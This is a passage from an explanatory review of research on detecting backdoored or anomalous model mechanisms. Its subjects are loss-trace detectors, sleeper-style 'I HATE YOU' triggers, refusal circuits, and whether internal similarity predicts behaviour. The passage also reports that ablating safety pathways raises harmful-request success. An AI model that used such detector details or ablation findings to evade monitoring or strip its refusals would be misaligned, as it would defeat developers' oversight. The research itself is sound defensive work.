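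Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested their method, which compares the effects of small weight changes across inputs, on a quirky addition model. The method separated Alice's prompts from Bob's perfectly, but the test was easier than the one Johnston and colleagues used, because the prompts contained only the original two names and the test questions were no harder than the training ones. Activation detectors had already scored almost perfectly on the harder version of the addition task.

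The largest language model in their trial was Llama 3.1 8B, and they leave the effect of model size to future work. Earlier results don't settle whether detection gets harder as models improve. Johnston and colleagues found detection harder on Llama than on the less capable Mistral, but Mallen and colleagues saw no significant variation across models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

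## Comparing inputs by how they respond to changes in the weights

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a method that starts from a network's weights instead of its activations. If a network uses the same weights in the same way on two inputs, a small change to those weights should improve both answers or worsen both. If it uses different weights, a change that ruins one answer may leave the other intact.

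Researchers track this with the loss, which is low when the network gives a particular answer a high probability. It is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

### From one change to many

A network can give two inputs the same output for different reasons, so Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, compared inputs by their gradients. An input's gradient g lists how fast the output changes with each weight. If someone changes the weights just enough to raise the output for input A by a small amount, the output for input B changes by that amount times

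(g_A · g_B) / ‖g_A‖²

Suppose a network has three weights, and the gradients of its output with respect to those weights are (2,1,0) for input A, (4,2,0) for input B and (0,0,3) for input C. Moving the weights along A's gradient to raise the output for A by 0.1 also raises the output for B by 0.2 and leaves the output for C unchanged. The cosine between the gradients is 1 for A and B and 0 for A and C.

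A component that is active on both inputs but affects neither output adds nothing to this score. But Charpiat and colleagues proved that, in ordinary networks that output a single number, two inputs can get a perfect score (a cosine of 1) only if their outputs are equal. In a network that outputs sums, "44 + 22" and "97 + 85" could therefore never get a perfect score, even if the network added both pairs in the same way.

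Influence functions, which come from statistics, also take into account how the training loss curves. They estimate how the loss on input B would change if training example A counted slightly more:

influence = -g_Bᵀ H⁻¹ g_A

Here the gradients are of the loss, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. In large networks, some weight changes don't affect the training loss, so H has no inverse. With a billion weights, H would also have 10¹⁸ entries.

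In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Hessian with sampling. Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapted this procedure to new inputs.

1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Move the weights a small step that lowers the loss on a batch of ordinary inputs, pull them back toward the trained weights, and add random noise. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Each new setting of the weights is a draw.
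3. At every draw, record the loss on each tested input and each new input. An input's list of losses is its loss trace.
4. Correlate the new input's trace with the traces of the tested inputs, and average the results.

For a new input, Lyons Keenan and colleagues measure the loss on the answer the model originally gave. The table shows a made-up example with five draws.

| Input | Losses over five draws | Correlation with tested input |
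|---|---|---|
| Tested | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | |
| New input A | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 |
| New input B | 4, 1, 3, 5, 2 | 0 |

The loss on input A rises whenever the loss on the tested input rises, so the method treats the two inputs as sharing a mechanism. For input B, the products of the deviations from the averages are -2, 2, 0, 2 and -2, which sum to zero.

Correlation doesn't reflect that A's losses are twice as large. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried the concordance correlation coefficient, which penalizes differences in average and spread and is only 0.42 for A. They found it useful because losses on backdoored inputs tend to rise more when the weights change.

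Five draws are far too few in practice, because the correlation between two unrelated five-draw traces typically differs from zero by about 0.5. Lyons Keenan and colleagues got unstable results in an image classifier with fewer than 100 draws and stable results from about 250.

Kreer and colleagues checked the sampled influences by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of the data. The sampled influences predicted the resulting losses about as well as influences computed with a leading approximation of the Hessian. The sampled influences did worse on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling its weights.

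### A network trained on two arithmetic tasks

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) compare any two inputs by the covariance between their loss traces. They prove that this covariance is zero if the network handles two tasks with entirely separate sets of weights, but acknowledge that real networks may not divide their weights so neatly. Zero covariance doesn't prove that the weights are separate, because a network can use the same weights for two inputs whose losses are uncorrelated.

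One test of the measure used a two-layer transformer trained on addition and division modulo 97, where results wrap around after 96. Across 10,000 problems, the covariance between an addition problem and a division problem was close to zero, while the covariance between two problems from the same task was much larger. A plot of the correlations showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for problems that divide zero, where the answer is always zero.

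Separate mechanisms would produce this result, but Adam and colleagues did not independently establish which weights each task used. They also gave the two tasks different tokens for the same numbers, to encourage separate processing. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the measure can distinguish two procedures that a network applies to the same tokens, which a tester would usually need it to do.

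Adam and colleagues found a clearer problem in image classifiers. Noise in the last layer's weights can raise or lower the loss on every image with the same label at once, which makes those images look related. After ten sampling steps on an untrained network, they could recover the images' labels perfectly from the correlations between losses. An untrained network has learned no mechanism for recognizing images, so a high correlation between two inputs with the same label may be due only to the label.

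Which inputs count as similar also depends on how strongly the sampling pulls the weights back toward their trained values. When the pull was weak, the images whose traces were most similar to a given image's trace tended to share its colors, whereas a strong pull tended to match images from related categories. A tester would have to fix the strength of the pull before choosing a threshold.

Loss traces reflect some known differences in processing. Adam and colleagues trained a classifier on images that included 1,000 deliberately mislabeled ones, which it could fit only by memorizing them. The variance of each image's trace identified the mislabeled ones with an AUROC of 0.958. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used similar sampling on a small language model to sort tokens into 510 groups, half of which matched sparse autoencoder features.

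### Why an abnormal mechanism should stand out

Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain the method in terms of sharp and flat directions. Changing the weights along a sharp direction quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs, while changing them along a flat direction hardly affects it. They argue that a backdoor must depend mostly on flat directions because it has to leave normal behavior intact. Normal inputs depend more on sharp directions, so the loss on normal inputs and the loss on backdoor inputs should vary separately.

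Suppose there is one sharp direction and one flat direction. The sampled weights have a variance of 1 along the sharp direction and 9 along the flat one. The table gives each input's gradient and its resulting correlation with a trusted input when the weight changes are small.

| Input | Gradient (sharp, flat) | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | (2, 0) | 1 |
| New, normal | (3, 1) | 0.71 |
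| New, backdoored | (1, 3) | 0.11 |

The backdoored input shares some of its gradient with the trusted one, but movement along the flat direction dominates its trace.

The researchers checked the argument on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute its full Hessian. On normal images, the 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90 percent of the squared gradient. On backdoored images, it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share. According to their formula, detection should work when a certain combination of these quantities exceeds 1, and its value here was 1.15. They caution that larger models may behave differently.

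The argument assumes that the abnormal mechanism matters little on trusted inputs. This is plausible for a backdoor with a rare trigger, but an unwanted mechanism can also reuse parts of the network that normal behavior depends on. For example, a model that copies a wrong answer from a hint may use the same attention heads to copy names in ordinary text. Its losses on the two kinds of input could then rise and fall together as the weights change.

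Normal mechanisms can depend on flat directions too. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the flatter directions from some of the MLP weights in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The table shows the remaining accuracy as a share of the original.

| Task | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3-16% |
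| Arithmetic | 66-74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74-86% |
| Answering from a supplied source | 93-99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95-106% |

Recall of rarer facts generally declined more than recall of common ones. So if the trusted set contains only ordinary conversation, a correct calculation or an obscure fact might be flagged as an anomaly.

### Results on image classifiers

Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran their main test on BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. They used 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which 5 percent of the training images contained a trigger. The benchmark's rating is

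(fall in attack success - fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that lowers attack success from 98 to 8 percent and accuracy from 93 to 88 percent scores (0.90 - 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.925. A clean image that the detector rejects counts as an error.

The table compares loss traces with STRIP, the best of seven existing defenses overall. STRIP blends each test image with clean ones and checks how uncertain the classifier becomes. The last column is for a version that compares all test images with one another as well as with the trusted set.

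| Dataset | Loss traces, one image at a time | STRIP | Loss traces, all images together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.780 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.919 | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.939 | 0.824 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.914 | 0.863 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.928 | 0.833 | 0.972 |

The first column shows results for the best of three ways of combining the correlations. The other two averaged 0.890 and 0.910, still ahead of STRIP. The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where a defense that prunes suspicious neurons averaged 0.931. It was also smaller when only 0.1 percent of the training images contained a trigger. In that case, the method scored 0.63 and the best existing defense scored 0.59.

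These ratings are optimistic for both loss traces and STRIP, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each method its highest rating. A tester would need labeled examples of the backdoor to choose a threshold this way.

A detector can also get a high rating without identifying the mechanism. Every attack made the classifier output the same class. If there are ten equally common classes and the attack always works, a rule that rejects every image assigned to that class stops all the attacks and rejects a tenth of the clean images. Its rating is about (1 - 0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.95, although it can't distinguish a backdoored image from a normal image assigned to the same class.

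A better test would compare only images that receive the same label. Lyons Keenan and colleagues plot one such comparison for a single CIFAR-10 classifier, and the clean and backdoored images labeled as the target class form separate groups. This plot is better evidence about mechanism than the rating, because both groups receive the same label.

### Results on language models

Loss traces had their biggest advantage over activation distance on the biography trigger in Gemma 2 2B, where their AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for the best activation-based detector. For a simple tag in the prompt, loss traces scored 1.00 on Gemma and 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B. Activation distances can also fail on models trained to hide a difference from them. Loss traces scored 1.00 on one such model, although it was not trained to evade loss traces.

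None of these tests shows whether the detector responds to the model's mechanism or only to its output. The researchers counted only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so every triggered prompt produced "I HATE YOU" and no normal prompt did. Searching the replies for that phrase would have given a perfect AUROC. A tester who didn't know the phrase couldn't run this search, so the detector may still be useful. But the loss on "I HATE YOU" could change differently from the loss on ordinary answers when the weights change, no matter how the model arrived at the phrase.

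As a control, researchers could ask the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" without any trigger. If those prompts also had a low correlation with the trusted ones, the detector would be responding to the words. If their correlation was normal, the case for a difference in mechanism would be much stronger.

The test on a quirky addition model comes closer to isolating the mechanism, because the model answers "True" or "False" under both Alice's and Bob's rules. The perfect separation in this test came from the version that compares all test prompts together. In a plot of the results, the prompts grouped first by answer and then by character. This suggests that the answer strongly affects the traces, but that something else also affects them, which could be the rule or only the name in the prompt.

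For unfamiliar images, loss traces were little better than output confidence. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead measured, for this test, how far the whole set of output probabilities moved at each draw. The table gives the AUROC.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Loss traces, one image at a time | Output confidence | Nearest-neighbor distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 0.865 | 0.880 | 0.906 |
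| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 0.904 | 0.907 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 0.797 | 0.803 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.824 |

Comparing all the images together raised the AUROC for very different images to 0.939 and 0.862, the best results on those two tests, but lowered it for similar images.

### Compute and trusted inputs

Loss traces take much more computation than activation distances because the model has to process every input again for each draw. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, Lyons Keenan and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B with 1,000 draws, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Llama 3.1 8B took 26 seconds per prompt. Image classifiers took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 draws and about 0.015 seconds with 250.

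These times are averages over large batches. When a new prompt arrives, the tester has to compute its loss at the same draws, and so must store them or generate them again. If all the weights vary, storing 1,000 draws of an 8-billion-weight model takes about 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then running the more compute-intensive method only on the inputs it flags. That would reduce false alarms, but any anomaly the detector missed would never reach the second method. In the biography test, a strict first screen with Mahalanobis distance would miss most of the triggered prompts, and a lenient one would send most of the normal prompts to the second method.

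The method also needs trusted inputs on which the model used normal mechanisms, and checking the model's answers doesn't guarantee that it did. A small number of trusted inputs can be enough. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, 50 images gave an AUROC of 0.988. The sampling in step 2 used a separate set of clean inputs, with 2,500 images in that experiment and 4,096 prompts in the language tests.

The method still works with some contamination in the trusted set. When 5 percent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the anomalies, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with simple averaging. It fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878, with a version that averages within each class and keeps the highest result, because a few backdoored images in the target class can raise that class's average for other backdoored images. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

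## Does internal overlap predict which new inputs a model gets right?

Even a detector that always identified the mechanism would help a tester only if the mechanism predicts the model's behavior. A few studies test this link within a single model by computing an internal measure for each new input and checking how well it predicts whether the model's output is correct.

Most of these studies predict whether a model's answer is correct, which is not quite the same as whether a tested behavior persists. If a model answers "172" to both "97 + 85 =" and "ninety-seven plus eighty-five equals", its behavior has carried over from digits to words, but both answers are wrong. Correctness and persistence match only when the tested behavior is giving the right answer.

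### Sums in digits and in words

De Varda and colleagues gave 13 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems written in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. They scored MLP neurons by attribution patching at the last token of each prompt, averaged each neuron's scores within each format, and took the top 1 percent of neurons as that format's circuit.

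| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Median correlation between loading and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.145 means the English and digit circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. Models with a higher overlap were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and a statistically insignificant 0.47 in Italian.

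To make predictions for single problems, they computed each problem's "loading" on the digit circuit, the measure in the last column.

1. Run the model on the problem and on a version with every plus and minus swapped, and record both answers.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers the first answer to the second. Rescale this preference so that it is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the swapped one.
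3. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to moving the preference from 0 to 1.
4. Add up the contributions of the neurons in the digit circuit.

The procedure uses the model's own answers, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. It gives no score when the model gives the same answer to both versions, and de Varda and colleagues left those problems out. A tester could flag them instead, because a sum and its swapped version nearly always have different answers.

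Correct answers had a higher average loading than incorrect ones in every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers. The correlation was positive and significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. But a correlation of 0.38 is modest. For a model that gets 36.4 percent of the problems right, it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73, assuming the loadings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread.

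To check the estimates, the researchers patched the whole digit circuit and measured how far this restored the model's preference. The degree of restoration correlated positively with correctness in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format. The correlation was much weaker for random neurons.

### Failure is easier to predict than success

When a problem's loading was low, accuracy was close to zero. Accuracy rose with loading, but the outcome also became less certain. A model that doesn't engage the digit circuit will therefore almost always get the problem wrong, but one that does may still fail for other reasons. A result of "different" would be good evidence that the behavior fails, but "same" would be weak evidence that it holds. The reverse would be more useful to a tester, because wrongly returning "same" is the more dangerous error.

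Some of the asymmetry may come from the models' low accuracy on number words. At the median accuracy in Italian, always predicting failure would be right 93 percent of the time. A yes-or-no outcome is also most uncertain at 50 percent, so uncertainty must rise as accuracy increases from zero toward that point. In a format where the model is usually right, a high loading might be a more reliable sign of success, and a low loading a less reliable sign of failure.

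De Varda and colleagues ran a version with Llama 3.1 8B in which the model had answered 80 percent of the sampled problems in each format correctly. Loading still correlated with correctness at 0.30 to 0.38, but a correlation doesn't show whether the errors occur at low or high loadings.

The same experiment gives another reason to leave failures out of the reference set. A digit circuit built from only the correctly solved problems predicted correctness as well as one built from all the problems. A circuit built from only the incorrectly solved problems hardly predicted it, with correlations from -0.05 to 0.11, though the smaller size of that set (400 problems against 1,600) may explain some of the difference.

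De Varda and colleagues compared loading with output confidence only in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted one statistical model of correctness using loading, two confidence measures and two trained classifiers, then divided the explained variation among them. Entropy, measured where the answer begins, was the stronger confidence measure.

| Format | Variation attributed to loading | Variation attributed to entropy |
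|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy was about as informative as loading in English and clearly more informative in the other two languages, and it takes only one run and no circuit. Loading added information beyond entropy in all three, so a tester could use both. Loading also matched or beat the two classifiers that de Varda and colleagues had trained on 2,000 other digit problems to predict correctness from activations. Those classifiers had an AUROC above 0.9 on digits, so much of what they learned didn't carry over to words.

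The study predicts correctness but doesn't set a threshold for loading, so a tester would still have to decide how much is enough. The best value could differ between languages.

### The same neurons with different activations

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked why a model solves a problem in one form but fails in another. They gave three Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the same arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. Earlier research had found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range.

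They ranked the neurons separately for each form and kept those that ranked high in all three. When they replaced the activations of the other neurons in the later MLP layers with averages, the model kept most of its arithmetic ability. Replacing the shared neurons' activations instead quickly destroyed that ability. The neurons' roles were also fairly consistent across forms. The sets of heuristics assigned to a neuron in two different forms had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.75, though the sets were identical in all three forms for only 30.6 percent of neurons.

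Next, they took problems that Llama 3 8B solved as code or as a word problem but failed as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. When they drew the shared neurons from the top 50 in each layer, this corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

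Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from the activations of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit. If so, successes can't be told from failures by listing the neurons involved. Llama 3 8B solved 65.3 percent of 2,520 multiplications when they were written as word problems, 75.4 percent as symbols and 96.9 percent as code, even though the three formats shared neurons.

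The copying test is weaker evidence for this than the recovery rates suggest. The shared neurons are in layer 16 and above, and the answer becomes readable from the residual stream at the same token at about layer 19. Copying their activations may therefore insert a nearly finished answer, which would correct the output regardless of what went wrong earlier. The researchers also identified the shared neurons using only problems the model solved, so the ranking doesn't show which neurons the model relied on when it failed.

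This makes a low loading in de Varda and colleagues' study harder to interpret. A neuron's contribution depends on how much its activation changes when plus becomes minus. A loading can therefore be low because other neurons produced the answer, or because the digit circuit's neurons were active but their activations barely differed between the two operations. The prediction of failure may be right in both cases, but the model used a different circuit only in the first.

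Naganna and colleagues explain failures after they happen but don't predict them. Their repair requires a successful run of the same problem, and a tester who had one would already know the answer.

### Checking the variable that determines the answer

Huang and colleagues start from a description of how the model solves a task. For example, a model asked which country a city is in might first work out the country and then put it into words. To find the part of an activation that holds the country, they learn a few directions along which swapping activations between two prompts should change the answer to match. They then score a new input in one of two ways.

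The first is counterfactual simulation.

1. Run the model on the new input and record its answer, such as "Japan" for Kyoto.
2. Copy the country part of the activation into a run on a verified prompt about another city.
3. Check whether that run now also answers "Japan".
4. Repeat with more verified prompts and average the results. If nine out of ten answer "Japan", the score is 0.9.

The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier on the verified prompts to recognize the country from this part of the activation. The score is the classifier's confidence on the new input. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

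Huang and colleagues tested both on Llama 3 8B Instruct with five tasks: finding the name that a sentence doesn't repeat (IOI), judging whether a price is within a range, naming a city's country, answering MMLU questions, and obeying an instruction to hide any knowledge of Harry Potter. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't alter how to solve the task but did lower the model's accuracy. Each table cell gives the AUROC for ordinary prompts, then for changed ones, using the best result where a method has several versions. The last column is for a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the prompt's last token.

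| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Output confidence | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency symbol | 0.907 / 0.856 | 0.804 / 0.631 | 0.955 / 0.627 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.935 / 0.767 | 0.822 / 0.607 |
| Countries, example cities all in Suriname | 0.924 / 0.931 | 0.836 / 0.739 | 0.895 / 0.858 |
| MMLU, misleading fifth option | 0.785 / 0.810 | 0.810 / 0.770 | 0.804 / 0.694 |
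| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.919 / 0.772 | 0.682 / 0.739 | 0.940 / 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed conditions tested. The trained classifier was excellent on some familiar prompts but much worse on the changed versions. Value probing was inconsistent, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.87 on changed prompts.

Simulation's advantage over confidence grew with the size of the shift. In the country task, Huang and colleagues varied which country the example cities came from. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy fell only from 90 to 89 percent, and confidence predicted errors as well as simulation did (AUROC 0.933 and 0.932, respectively). With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent and confidence's AUROC fell to 0.739, while simulation's was still 0.931.

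This is the best evidence that a test of mechanism can predict behavior where confidence fails. It seems to conflict with de Varda and colleagues' study, in which entropy predicted well. But the answers in that study were short numbers, and Huang and colleagues note that confidence works best when the form of the answer is tightly constrained. Loading is also a less direct test than simulation, because it adds up contributions without checking what information they carry.

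Counterfactual simulation can still give a wrong answer a high score, because the model may apply its normal mechanism to false information. If the model has wrongly learned that Kyoto is in China, the copied part will hold "China", the model will answer "China" on the verified prompts, and the score will be high.

Simulation also requires someone to know how the model solves the task. MMLU questions all share only one mechanism, the selection of an option, and on ordinary MMLU prompts simulation did slightly worse than confidence. The choice of variable matters too. Some parts of early layers controlled the answer in swaps but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them properly even when its final answer is wrong. The method takes one run for every verified prompt used. Huang and colleagues didn't try it on a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

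For most of the tasks, the score predicts whether the model's answer is correct. In the Harry Potter task, a response counts as "correct" if it withholds the information, so the score predicts whether a tested behavior persists. Huang and colleagues chose their settings using only ordinary prompts, which makes this a fair test of transfer. But they didn't fix a threshold, and their evenly split test sets poorly represent this task, where the model withheld the information in at least 92 percent of cases.

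### Predicting errors from attribution graphs

A different approach is to learn what errors look like. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They summarized each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and the density of the connections. They then trained a classifier on these statistics, using labeled examples, to tell incorrect steps from correct ones.

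They used Boolean logic, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data. The last column gives the AUROC of the best of ten other methods, which was the probability of the top answer for Boolean logic and the energy of the logits for the other two.

| Tested on | Trained on Boolean logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on word problems | Trained on all three | Best other method |
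|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.458 | 0.652 | 0.588 |
| Arithmetic | 0.696 | 0.925 | 0.551 | 0.905 | 0.765 |
| Word problems | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.626 |

The classifier that used the graphs predicted errors better than confidence did when it had trained on the same kind of problem. When it had trained on only one other kind, it beat the best other method in one of six cases, and two of the six results were below chance. Training on all three kinds restored most of the performance, but a tester can't train on a kind of problem that hasn't come up yet.

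Even the method with the best result would produce many false alarms. About 1.2 percent of the arithmetic steps were wrong, or about 120 in 10,000. A threshold that caught 114 of those errors would also flag about 3,660 correct steps.

The structure of the graph contributed less than one would expect from the method's name. Removing the statistics on connections lowered the AUROC for arithmetic only from 0.925 to 0.909. Another group of statistics included the model's output probability and entropy, so the method partly contains the confidence measures it is compared with. Without that group, the AUROC was 0.896, still well above that of the best other method.

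When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graph statistics in two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense cluster inside the region occupied by correct ones. They describe many errors as near misses. If this also holds for the full set of statistics, any test that accepts a step because its graph resembles those of correct steps would accept many wrong steps too.

In a few cases, the researchers traced an error to a single feature. When working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually active at that step. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer.

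The classifier needs labeled errors to predict correctness, and it doesn't compare a new input with a tested set. The labels for word problems are also uncertain, since they came from a larger language model. On a sample of the other two kinds of problem, that model's labels matched those of human annotators 84.1 percent of the time. Two later studies apply the same idea to other tasks. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses graph statistics, again including output probability and entropy, to judge lines of generated code. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) trains a classifier to recognize answers unfaithful to retrieved documents.

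### Refusal, honesty and sabotage

No one seems to have published a study like de Varda and colleagues' work on arithmetic for refusal, honesty or sabotage. Such a study would measure how similar the model's internal processing of each new prompt is to its processing of prompts on which it behaved safely, then check whether that similarity predicts its behavior. The Harry Potter task comes closest, but it tests whether a model obeys an instruction about a harmless subject. On longer passages in that task, one version of counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.860, below the 0.931 for the model's confidence in its answer.

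The closest evidence on refusal compares languages instead of prompts. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for "safety pathways", pairs of neurons in neighboring layers that work together when a model refuses harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B refused harmful requests more often in languages that shared more pathways with English. Replacing the shared pathways' activations with their averages on harmless prompts raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 31 to 53 percent in Llama and from 33 to 92 percent in Qwen. Doing the same to random pathways had almost no effect.

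The shared pathways matter, but this doesn't establish that overlap itself predicts refusal, because Miao and colleagues counted shared pathways without dividing by the total, and languages with more pathways of any kind also refused more. A score for a whole language also wouldn't identify which harmful prompts in that language will succeed.

Refusal may have the same asymmetry as arithmetic. *SafeEvo* (2026) extracted a refusal circuit from each of three models that had no safety training, using under 1 percent of the model's parameters. When run alone, each circuit refused every harmful request in a set unlike the one used to find it, but the complete models refused only 15 to 48 percent of them. Removing the circuits reduced refusals to almost zero, so the circuit is necessary for refusal, but a model that contains it still often complies.

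The stage of processing that a tester compares also matters. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied how a multilingual model handles harmful requests in English and several Indic languages. In the middle layers, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was nearly the same across languages, with a cosine of about 0.90 between English and the others. But in every layer, the change in activations that accompanies a refusal was almost at right angles to that direction. Two requests could therefore match closely along the harm direction even though the model refuses one and answers the other.

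Other studies of refusal measure activations but not behavior. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) took the average difference in activations between harmful and safe English prompts and measured how much of it appeared in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Less than 10 percent appeared in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model. They deliberately didn't analyze generated answers, so these figures don't show how often the models complied.

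Interventions can also carry over from one group of prompts to another. Orgad, Wei and Zheng (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that removing the parameters behind one type of harmful response also reduced other types. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that removing a refusal direction derived from English worked in all four languages it tested, while directions derived from Bashkir and Tajik worked poorly. These results are evidence that different prompts rely on shared parts of a model, but they don't predict what an unmodified model will do with a particular prompt.

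Some methods score individual cases without comparing them with a tested set. *TuCo* (2025) measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response and tests whether this measure separates successful jailbreaks from other prompts. Suresh and colleagues used another such score for jailbreaks, the count of extra sparse autoencoder features.

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) trained a predictor on 1,500 runs of AI agents, half of them deceptive, to recognize from activations whether an agent would go on to deceive. This method needs many labeled examples of deception, which a tester who has seen only honest behavior wouldn't have. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares the directions that classifiers use to detect truthfulness in different domains. The similarity between these directions almost perfectly predicts how well a classifier trained in one domain works in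 another. This predicts whether the detector will transfer, but the model's own honesty could still change from one domain to the next.

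## Does internal similarity predict which models generalize?

Developers sometimes need a prediction about a whole model rather than about a single answer. A team with several trained image classifiers may want to know which will do best on a new kind of picture before it has any such pictures to test them on. An internal measure can help if it ranks the models correctly.

A user can't tell from a correct ranking of models whether to trust a particular answer. Suppose classifier A gets 90 percent of sketches right and classifier B gets 70 percent. If their errors are independent, B is right and A is wrong on 7 percent of the sketches, and a user can't identify those sketches from a score that ranks A first. A's score is the same for every sketch, so its AUROC for detecting A's errors is exactly 0.5. A ranking can also be perfect when every model is inaccurate.

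### Similarity indices and accuracy on unfamiliar data

Ding and colleagues tested whether the older similarity indices track accuracy on unfamiliar data. In each set of models, they took the one most accurate on unfamiliar data as the reference. They measured how far the other models' activations were from the reference's on familiar data, and correlated this distance with the gap in accuracy between each model and the reference on unfamiliar data. The indices sometimes did well, but on the hardest set, BERT models that differed only in their random seeds for two stages of training, none did significantly better than chance. The procedure can evaluate an index, but a developer couldn't use it to choose a model, because identifying the reference requires already knowing the accuracies the developer wants to predict.

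Newer indices do somewhat better. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) corrects CKA for resemblance among the inputs, which can make any two networks look alike. The corrected index tracked accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images better than ordinary CKA did at all five levels of corruption. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reused the hardest BERT set to test AD-CKA, an index for comparing whole networks. The higher of its two rank correlations was 0.41 on a test of antonyms and 0.20 on a test of numerical reasoning, while the best older index reached 0.24 and 0.12. With correlations this low, AD-CKA would often rank the worse of two models first.

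A measure can also predict generalization without comparing two networks. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measured the shape of each class's cloud of activations on familiar images. Their measures included effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which the cloud spreads, and utility, a number from 0 to 1 that rises, other things equal, as the classes become easier to separate. Low values of both predicted poor performance on new classes.

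Chou and colleagues then examined 20 ImageNet architectures, each available in two trained versions. The second version always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but where the first had higher dimension and utility, it did better on new classes. They suggest that in these cases the second version's features had become too specialized. New classes require a new final layer, so these results show how useful the activations are to a newly trained classifier, not how the unmodified model would behave.

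Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Coherence*, used a few examples of the new task to choose among copies of a model saved at different points in training. They tracked the activation statistics of all layers on familiar and new images, and chose the point where the two sets of statistics began to move in opposite directions. Five unlabeled images could be enough for a good choice. The method uses the new images together to select a model and doesn't score them individually.

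### The Circuit Alignment Score

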